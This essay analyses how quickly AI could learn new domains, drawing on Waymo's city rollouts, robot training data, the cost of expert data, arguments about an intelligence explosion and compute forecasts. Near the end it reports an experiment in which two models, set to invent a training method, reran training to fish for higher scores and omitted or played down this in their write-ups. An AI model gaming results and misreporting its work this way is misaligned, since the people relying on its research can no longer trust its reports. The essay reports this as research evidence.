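The network that steers a car has to fit in the memory of the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if nothing else used the memory. The human brain has several thousand times that many synapses.

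The Chinchilla formula for language models can be used to estimate how much more data a limit on network size could require. The baseline is the network size and amount of data that reach a given loss with the least compute. With DeepMind's original exponents, a network half that size needs 2.4 times as much data to reach the same loss, and one a fifth of the size needs about 26 times as much. Below about a tenth of the size, no amount of data is enough. Driving will have different exponents, but if it follows a similar formula, some of the huge mileage compensates for a small onboard network and is only weak evidence about the learning algorithm.

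To get around the limit, Waymo trains large models in data centres and uses them to train smaller ones that fit in the car. It also gives the car a detailed map, so the network doesn't have to store every junction in its parameters.

### How long Phoenix and Tampa took

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. The public first rode in its cars in April 2017 (Waymo, 2018), and on 8 October 2020 Waymo announced that it was opening a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix (Waymo, 2020). By then the company had worked on the technology for more than eleven years and had carried passengers around Phoenix for three and a half.

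Tampa went much faster. The dates come from Waymo's *From the road* (2025), the July and October 2026 posts in the same series, and *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

| Date | Step in Tampa |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Waymo announces that its cars will arrive within days |
| 8 July 2026 | It says the cars will soon drive without a specialist behind the wheel |
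| 1 September 2026 | The first members of the public ride |
| 14 October 2026 | Anyone with the app can order a ride |

Tampa therefore took nine to eleven months, depending on which opening is counted. That is about a quarter of the time between the first passengers and the driverless service in Phoenix, or 7 to 8 percent of the time between 2009 and that service. Counting from 2009 gives the better measure of a first domain, because the company then had no earlier driving system to reuse.

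Waymo was also preparing several cities at once. Its *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on a single day in February. Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout* (2025) counted five cities where the company operated in December 2025. By 1 September 2026, it operated in 14. The work per city may have fallen by more than the time per city, although Waymo also had far more cars and money than in 2017.

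### What carried over

Even before this expansion, Waymo (2022) described testing in 13 states to make its software work in different places, so that engineers could concentrate on what was new in each, such as the climate or particular road rules. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo says that when it enters a city, it now compares the software's driving there with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. The company says these peculiarities "are becoming fewer with every city". Successful transfer would have this effect, but the announcement gives no counts.

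The simulator carries over too, as does a program called the Critic, which reviews drives and flags bad ones so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. The component that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws is also reusable. The map, which Waymo calls a "prior", has to be made new for each city. Waymo (2023) described a procedure for test trips in which people first drive the cars around a new city to give the software context, and then the cars drive themselves with a specialist aboard.

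Waymo also uses the same software in different vehicles. Most of its cars in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas are Ojais, a newer van, and in July 2026 it was starting to run a Hyundai autonomously with a specialist present.

### Learning to drive and proving it

A self-driving car company entering a new city spends much of its time checking the software, working with emergency services and talking to officials. Checking alone can take more miles than learning. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm), so a company has to drive about 3/r miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. Showing that the software is at least that safe would therefore take about 240 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 44 years for a hundred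 cars that each drive 150 miles a day.

No company can collect that evidence separately in each city. It has to assume that safety in the old cities carries over to the new one, and published data don't yet test that assumption well. Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. But the data end in March 2026 and cover only urban roads that Waymo had already mapped in five cities. They include no public rides in Tampa, which had no public riders until September. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering unexpected situations they have no script for.

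An opening date can also make a city look easier than it is, because the service may cover only part of the city. *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (CleanTechnica, 2026) notes critics' objection that Waymo doesn't cover the whole of any city. The first driverless area in Phoenix was about 50 square miles of suburbs, according to *Waymo Launches World's First Robotaxi Service Without Safety Drivers* (The Robot Report). *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) gives the area there as nearly 24 miles, presumably square miles, which would make it about half the size of the Phoenix area.

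Delays are just as hard to interpret. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but by late August it had none of the three approvals it needed. The delay therefore doesn't show whether the software was ready for London's streets.

### Robots and substitutes for robot data

Waymo's cars collect data while they earn fares. A robot that can't yet do useful work needs another source of data, often people who steer it by remote control while it records their movements. Patel estimates, without giving a source, that developers have collected millions of hours of such demonstrations, and says robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. By comparison, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours.

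This comparison suggests that the arms are physically capable of much of the work and that the learning falls short. But the person's few hours came after decades of using their own hands. V-JEPA 2 is a closer match in this respect, because it trained on a million hours of video before it trained on 62 hours of robot recordings.

Even if video can replace much of the robot data, developers may still need to collect some. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, argues that surrogate data, such as simulations, videos of people, or recordings of people working with hand-held grippers, can supplement real robot data but can't replace it.

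Suppose a developer wants a robot to wash glasses and has thousands of hours of video of people doing it. People turn a slippery glass with five fingers, but the robot's gripper has two, so the video helps only with the parts of the job that both can do in the same way, such as carrying the glass to the sink. The developer could record people using two-fingered tongs so that the robot can copy more of what they do, but those recordings would not show the skill of a human hand.

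According to Levine, a more powerful model makes the problem worse because it is better at distinguishing videos of people from robot data. It learns a separate way of moving for each, so less carries over from people to robots. The developer could hide the difference, perhaps by painting the person's arm out of the video. Levine compares this to a lobotomy because it removes information the model could have used to work out how the robot should behave.

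Learning theory gives some support to the argument. In the fruit example, a learner limited to the ten flavours it knew could not make up for a missing eleventh with more tastings. Likewise, if a simulator leaves out how a wet glass slips, more hours in the simulator won't teach the robot about it.

But this doesn't determine how much real data a robot needs. One reader of Levine's essay points out that tennis players build most of their skill in drills, which are also a substitute for real matches. Another argues that videos of people may be better training data for a humanoid robot than recordings from other robots, because its hands are more like human hands than like a simple gripper. Even if Levine is right that real recordings are essential, they could make up a tiny share of the total, as robot recordings did for V-JEPA 2 and recorded actions did in a test of Dreamer 4.

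Even a large data requirement may be affordable. If an hour of demonstration cost $20, two million hours would cost $40 million. A developer that can pay this has little reason to find out whether a tenth of the data would be enough.

### What it costs to add a profession

Pretraining gives a language model broad knowledge of most office jobs, but developers still buy a great deal of training data from companies such as Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce it. Patel describes job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and consultants who write exemplary market research. The companies also sell practice environments, where models can attempt tasks and are scored. Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects tens of billions soon.

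The demonstrations matter because of how reinforcement learning works. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task many times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have a 5 percent chance of producing a success. If expert examples raise its success rate to one in 100, the chance is over 99 percent. Transfer could have the same effect, because a model that had learned enough from other subjects to succeed once in 100 attempts could start practising without expert examples.

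Patel's figure of at least hundreds of experts per skill allows a rough cost estimate. If 300 experts each worked 200 hours at $100 an hour, one skill would cost $6 million, not counting computation. That is far more than it costs to train one person, but spread over a billion uses it would be only 0.6 cents per use. For a task that comes up a thousand times in the model's lifetime, it would be $6,000 per use. Developers can therefore afford to buy data for a profession's common tasks, but would need much better transfer to cover the rare ones.

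The industry's growth doesn't show whether later professions cost less to add than earlier ones. If the cost per profession halved while developers bought data for four times as many professions, their spending would still double.

Other developers may pay much less for a skill once one company's model has it. Patel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. He attributes this to distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. A later developer then reuses the first one's expert data without buying it. Patel infers that data, rather than clever training methods, drives progress. This is plausible, but published research and cheaper computers also help developers catch up.

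### Does practice in mathematics help with law?

Reinforcement learning is easiest in mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. If training on those subjects also taught models to do other jobs, developers could spend much less on experts. Patel takes their spending as a sign that it doesn't teach models enough about those jobs.

Developers' need for high reliability weakens that inference. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of jobs correctly, while one that is right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent. A customer might find only the second model worth paying for. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as it is for noisy labels, reducing it from 5 percent to 1 percent takes 25 times as much data. So practice in mathematics could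 make a model nearly competent in law, and its developer would still buy a lot of legal data.

Unfamiliar games offer some indirect evidence of transfer. In experiments by Botos and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 solved over three times as many levels when it reasoned before acting. Developers teach models to reason largely through problems with checkable answers, so some of that skill seems to be useful elsewhere. However, turning reasoning off also removes most of the model's computation before each move, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

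A cleaner test would start with two copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would train one copy with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, train the other on additional general text using the same compute, and then compare them on law. They would also need to check which legal skills improved. Practice in mathematics can teach a model to check its work and abandon a bad approach, which are useful habits for a lawyer, but not which form a particular court requires. It may also fail to teach judgements that checkable problems don't reward, such as what to leave out of a letter to an anxious client.

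### Domains that companies choose

These records also cover only the domains that companies chose to enter. Suppose mastering a first domain took 100 units of data, and ten others remain. The existing system needs only 2 more units for each of three domains, and 90 for each of the other seven. A sensible company enters those three first, so its records at that point show that a new domain needs 2 percent as much data as the first, although the average over all ten is about 64 percent.

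The first domain is rarely typical either. Waymo opened in dry, suburban Phoenix, and a company that started in a snowy city with narrow streets might have needed longer. An easy first domain shortens the initial development time, which makes the benefit of transfer look too small. The two biases work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the dates alone which is larger.

A self-driving company announces when it opens in a city but has little reason to publish how often its software failed there beforehand. It could measure transfer directly by recording how well the unchanged software drives on arrival in a city, and then how many local miles it needs to reach the standard for opening. A company that sells a model for a profession could train another version without the expert data and compare the two. These tests would take time and computation, and a company whose product already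 works may see little commercial reason to run them.

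## Arguments about how fast AI could spread across domains

Companies rarely publish what transfer saved them, but a small cost model shows which numbers would matter. Let F be the shared cost, which pays for pretraining and for research that helps in every domain. Let m be the extra cost of data and training for each new domain. A company that enters K domains pays

F + K·m

Each domain also has a waiting time w, which is how long its data takes to arrive however much the company spends. For example, it takes at least five years to find out which patients are still healthy five years after an operation.

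The table applies the model to 100 domains, with two sets of invented amounts.

| | F dominates | m dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost F | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost per domain m | $2 million | $200 million |
| Total for 100 domains | $1.2 billion | $21 billion |
| Saving from halving F | 42% | 2% |
| Saving from halving m | 8% | 48% |

When F makes up most of the total cost, adding another domain costs almost nothing. If m makes up most of it instead, cheaper pretraining hardly helps, and the company needs better transfer. Real professions could be close to either case. If one office skill costs about $6 million, a rough estimate based on Dwarkesh Patel's figures, a profession that needs thirty such skills would cost about $180 million.

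The waits overlap if the company starts on every domain at once. With a wait of four months in 99 domains and five years in the hundredth, it could have the data for the 99 after four months. But if each domain needs results from the one before, the 99 short waits alone take 33 years.

The ability to copy a trained model matters as much as the cost of the data or computation used to train it. Suppose it costs $50,000 to train an accountant, and a country needs a million of them. Training them all costs $50 billion, because each person has to learn separately. A company that spends $200 million to train a model in accountancy pays 4,000 times the cost of training one person, but only 1/250 of the cost of training a million, because it can copy the model. Each copy still uses computation whenever it runs.

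### The argument for slow spread

People who expect AI to spread slowly usually argue that each domain needs its own data, that some data can be collected only as fast as real-world events happen, and that transfer is weak where data is scarce. If all three claims are true, m and w stay large in most domains, and AI becomes capable in them one at a time.

The first premise fits what developers do now, since they buy expert data skill by skill. But it describes current training methods, and a better method might need far less data.

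Separating slow data from private data clarifies the second premise. Recordings of psychotherapy are scarce because patients expect privacy, which also makes it hard for teachers of clinical psychology to show their students real sessions. Business deals are negotiated in private, and few people film themselves operating an obscure factory machine. These events happen every day, so permission or money could make the data available. Slow data also requires waiting, since the effects of ten years of a new kind of schooling on a child can't be observed until those years have passed.

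The third premise needs careful wording, because transfer saves the most when data in the new domain is scarce, as the tests on Python code showed. Transfer is weak, however, when the earlier data is also too sparse to cover what the new domain depends on, as with Barnett's invented biographies.

Sceptics of near-term general AI add that most jobs keep changing. In StarCraft, players invent new strategies all the time, and some top players suspect that people who played AlphaStar many times learned how to beat it. AlphaStar could not adapt because its parameters were fixed, and it had needed many thousands of years' worth of play to reach its level. The sceptics argue that if an AI system needs hundreds or thousands of times more data than a person, the job will always have changed by the time the system has learned it.

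That conclusion is too strong for current models, which can also learn from what is in their input. Epoch AI's EBR-bench measures how much a model improves over ten playthroughs of a board game. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially. This shows that a model can get better at something without thousands of attempts, though ten games provide much less experience than a year in a changing job.

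### Organisations that change slowly

Another argument is that AI may spread slowly even if it learns quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

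In the cost model, this adds a second wait, between having a capable model and being able to use it. A perfect learning algorithm would not shorten this wait. But Kapoor and colleagues don't treat it as fixed. They ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace part of a trial and how regulators could change their procedures.

The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming superintelligent actors in it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the comparison holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves by doing AI research. Even then, Narayanan doesn't expect a single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

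Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some support. It found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

### Wasteful training can still pay

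Patel agrees that models learn inefficiently but doesn't think this will keep them out of ordinary office work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who could work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on all of that code and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

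This works for tasks that many customers share and that stay fairly similar. It works less well for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, and Patel counts software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He says the AI companies plan to handle such jobs by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency.

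### What AlphaGo Zero seemed to imply

The idea that AI will quickly work out the hard part for itself predates today's language models. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero went from random to superhuman play at Go in three days. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could overtake people very fast. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one simple, powerful tool for one kind of problem doesn't show how many tools general intelligence needs.

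People also disagreed about whether AlphaGo Zero had learned efficiently. It played about 90 times as many games as a professional plays in a career. But it surpassed everything people had discovered about Go, so one could instead compare its number of games with all of humanity's. If 120 million people each played two games a day for 60 years, they would have played about 5 trillion games, roughly a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero.

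Both comparisons are rough, partly because most of those 5 trillion games repeated what earlier players already knew. The two totals also measure different things, since humanity's games are like F, the effort of working out the theory of Go, while a professional's career is like m, the effort of learning it from others. AlphaGo Zero had no teachers, so it had to do both at once.

### A better algorithm, discovered by AI

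Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the fullest case for fast spread in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought accepts that today's methods would need enormous amounts of data to automate the whole economy, but expects AI systems to replace those methods first. Once AI matches human researchers at AI research, it could improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre with little new hardware, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. One result would be an algorithm that learns a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer.

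In the cost model, the company would spend more on F to reduce m in every domain at once. For this to work, an algorithm developed on computer tasks would have to work on very different tasks too. Forethought argues that algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, but people also use it to learn string theory.

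The AlphaZero example isn't enough to support this argument, because the program still had to play a huge number of games to learn chess. Forethought's argument also requires the algorithm to stay efficient across domains, and the evidence on that is mixed. EfficientZero V2 learned many Atari games from two hours of play each, but with the same method it scored zero in Freeway.

People are the better example, because they learn very different jobs from modest amounts of practice. But people also designed those jobs, textbooks and training courses so that others could learn them, and work that nobody could learn never became a profession. Human learning may therefore transfer less widely than existing professions suggest, though those professions are still the work that AI companies want to automate.

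Forethought suggests a sensible test for transfer, in which developers would create an algorithm using coding and mathematics problems, then try it on the video game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. If it learned all of these quickly, it would probably learn many physical tasks quickly too. The test would be less informative about work where feedback takes years, because nobody could check the result in time.

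### Four months of recordings

Even an efficient learner needs real examples. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in that job. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

However, recordings of a thousand gardeners from May to August would include a lot of mowing but no winter work. Using more cameras captures common events sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a season, a recession or the slow result of a decision.

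Many companies would also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a private model that only the owner may use. Once one firm in an industry accepted, its rivals would find it hard to refuse. Such pressure is plausible where customers can switch easily, but less so for a court or a public hospital. Private models would also learn more slowly than one trained on many firms' data.

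### Do delays stop the acceleration?

Forethought concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. There is plenty of code to learn from, but little data on how good researchers choose which experiments to run. If practice on one kind of research task doesn't help much with others, developers may have to collect data for most parts of the work.

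After that, it argues, two more difficulties would follow. The first is a "paradigm tax" on techniques absent from human writing. Models understand the transformer so well partly because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about it. If a model invented a replacement, no such material would exist. The model could then perform worse than human researchers when working with its own invention, even though it matched them on older techniques. It could write its own tutorials and examples, but that would take computation, and models often learn less from such material than from human writing.

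The other requirement is high-quality data. Developers can now improve their data by paying better experts or by copying tasks from good software. To surpass the best people, AI has to create better examples than any that exist. AlphaGo Zero's search did this in Go, where exact rules and a definite winner showed which moves were better. Nobody has an equally reliable way to judge a research plan.

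According to Forethought, both factors slow every step of progress by about the same proportion, so each step can still be shorter than the last. Suppose the first major improvement in AI would take 12 months, and each later one would take three quarters as long as the one before it. The table shows the effect, in months, of different delays.

| Improvement | No delay | Every step takes 50% longer | The slowdown factor grows by half each time | Every step includes a three-month wait |
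|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Second | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 12 |
| Third | 6.8 | 10.1 | 22.8 | 9.8 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 7.6 | 25.6 | 8.1 |

Forethought is right about a constant percentage slowdown, but progress decelerates if the slowdown grows quickly enough. If each improvement needs a fixed three-month wait, such as for a long training run or a real-world test, the steps get shorter but never take less than three months.

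It isn't clear which case is realistic. The tax could rise if AI-invented methods become less like those in human textbooks. It could also fall, because each improvement in sample efficiency reduces the number of examples the next method needs. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but it has no measurements of how the tax changes.

Forethought also mentions a caveat that could matter more than either of these. Some new algorithms help mainly when developers train larger models, but hardware grows slowly during a software explosion. Forecasters often describe the returns to research by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Forethought says that holding training compute constant might halve its estimate of r. An r of 1.5 would then fall to 0.75,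 and progress would slow down. Forethought reasonably counts this as a limit on computation rather than data, but it could still prevent the discovery of the efficient algorithm.

Finally, the argument assumes that past software progress will continue. Forethought describes this progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and data, but elsewhere acknowledges that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. Much of the measured reduction in computation may come from better data. If so, past progress is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers, human or AI, know how to reduce the number of examples a model needs.

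### Asking models to invent a training method

Epoch AI tested part of the plan. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way to train a language model after pretraining. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' methods with one that people had recently published and that neither model had seen.

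The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and is itself an advance in sample efficiency. In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model learns only from whether its program passed. The new method also uses feedback such as error messages. The model recomputes its predictions for each token of its attempt with the error message added to its input. Training then moves its original predictions towards these better-informed ones, so the model can learn what to change even from a failed attempt.

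Neither model found anything comparable. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, Sol achieved 15 percent, apparently by adapting techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used these models as researchers would have to check all of their work.

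Newer models that had probably seen the published paper in training also fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea, not just coming up with one, remains difficult for models.

This is good evidence that these models could not yet do such research alone, but it covers only one problem. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers chose a human method that had already worked. Many human teams with 3,000 hours of processor time would have found nothing publishable either. For a fair comparison, Epoch would have to give several human teams the same problem and budget.

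Other evidence on open-ended work points the same way. In two case studies described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents produced. But the skills involved are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The models in Epoch's test may therefore be a poor guide to what models will do a year later.

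### Turning samples into a date

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid such arguments by calculating how much computation powerful AI would need. Her influential forecast estimated when companies could afford to train a model that would make the economy grow ten times faster. Filan (2021) interviewed her about the method in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

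Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed that the model would need about ten times as many. The size of the model gave its number of parameters, and past experience with neural networks suggested how many data points it takes to set them. The total is then

compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle factor is the horizon length, or how long a model has to act before it learns whether it did well. A language model gets feedback as soon as it predicts a word. A StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes first, and a student may work for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, a single data point can take an animal's whole life.

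The choice of horizon greatly affects how much computation training takes. Suppose a model performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹³ data points, a number chosen for illustration. Training takes 10²⁹ operations if each data point requires one second, 3.6 × 10³² if it requires an hour, and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it requires a year. Cotra's own estimates for different horizons ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

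Cotra also considered much lower and higher figures. A brain that runs for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ operations, which might be enough to train an AI if developers knew how to write down a baby's learning algorithm. Cotra gave this possibility little weight, because neural networks had always needed more practice than people. At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat the search that evolution carried out over more than a billion years.

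The method estimated when the computation would be affordable, and Cotra acknowledged that a lack of data or training environments could delay AI further. A review posted with *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum announcement of the forecast, argues that anyone who considers data the bottleneck can still use the framework by replacing the trend in computation with a trend in data collection.

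Cotra's forecast had a median date of about 2050, which now looks too late to many people. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that she predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. Effective compute, or computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. With the corrected figures, a later version of the model gives a date of around 2030 for artificial general intelligence.

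Most of the error came from the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra had based it mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for a harder task. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain.

The horizon length turned out to matter less than it seemed in 2020. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The testing organisation METR has measured the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that length rose from 30 seconds for a leading model in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

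METR's measure differs from Cotra's because it describes the tasks a model can do, not the tasks it trained on. A model that finishes a 12-hour task didn't need trillions of 12-hour attempts, since most of its training was predicting single tokens. Skills from short tasks evidently help with long ones. This is encouraging for the spread of AI because it suggests that m and w can be much smaller than the length of a job implies, at least in software, where METR's results are strongest.

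Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing some tasks to doing all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. Closing that gap would take about seven years at the growth rate Cotra expected, or about four at the rate measured since, before counting any help from AI systems that do research.

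These dates depend on the assumption that more effective compute can improve ability in any domain. But if part of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data, developers made some of that progress one domain at a time. The fast growth rate would then already include a good deal of spending on m, and would carry over only to domains where someone collects similar data.
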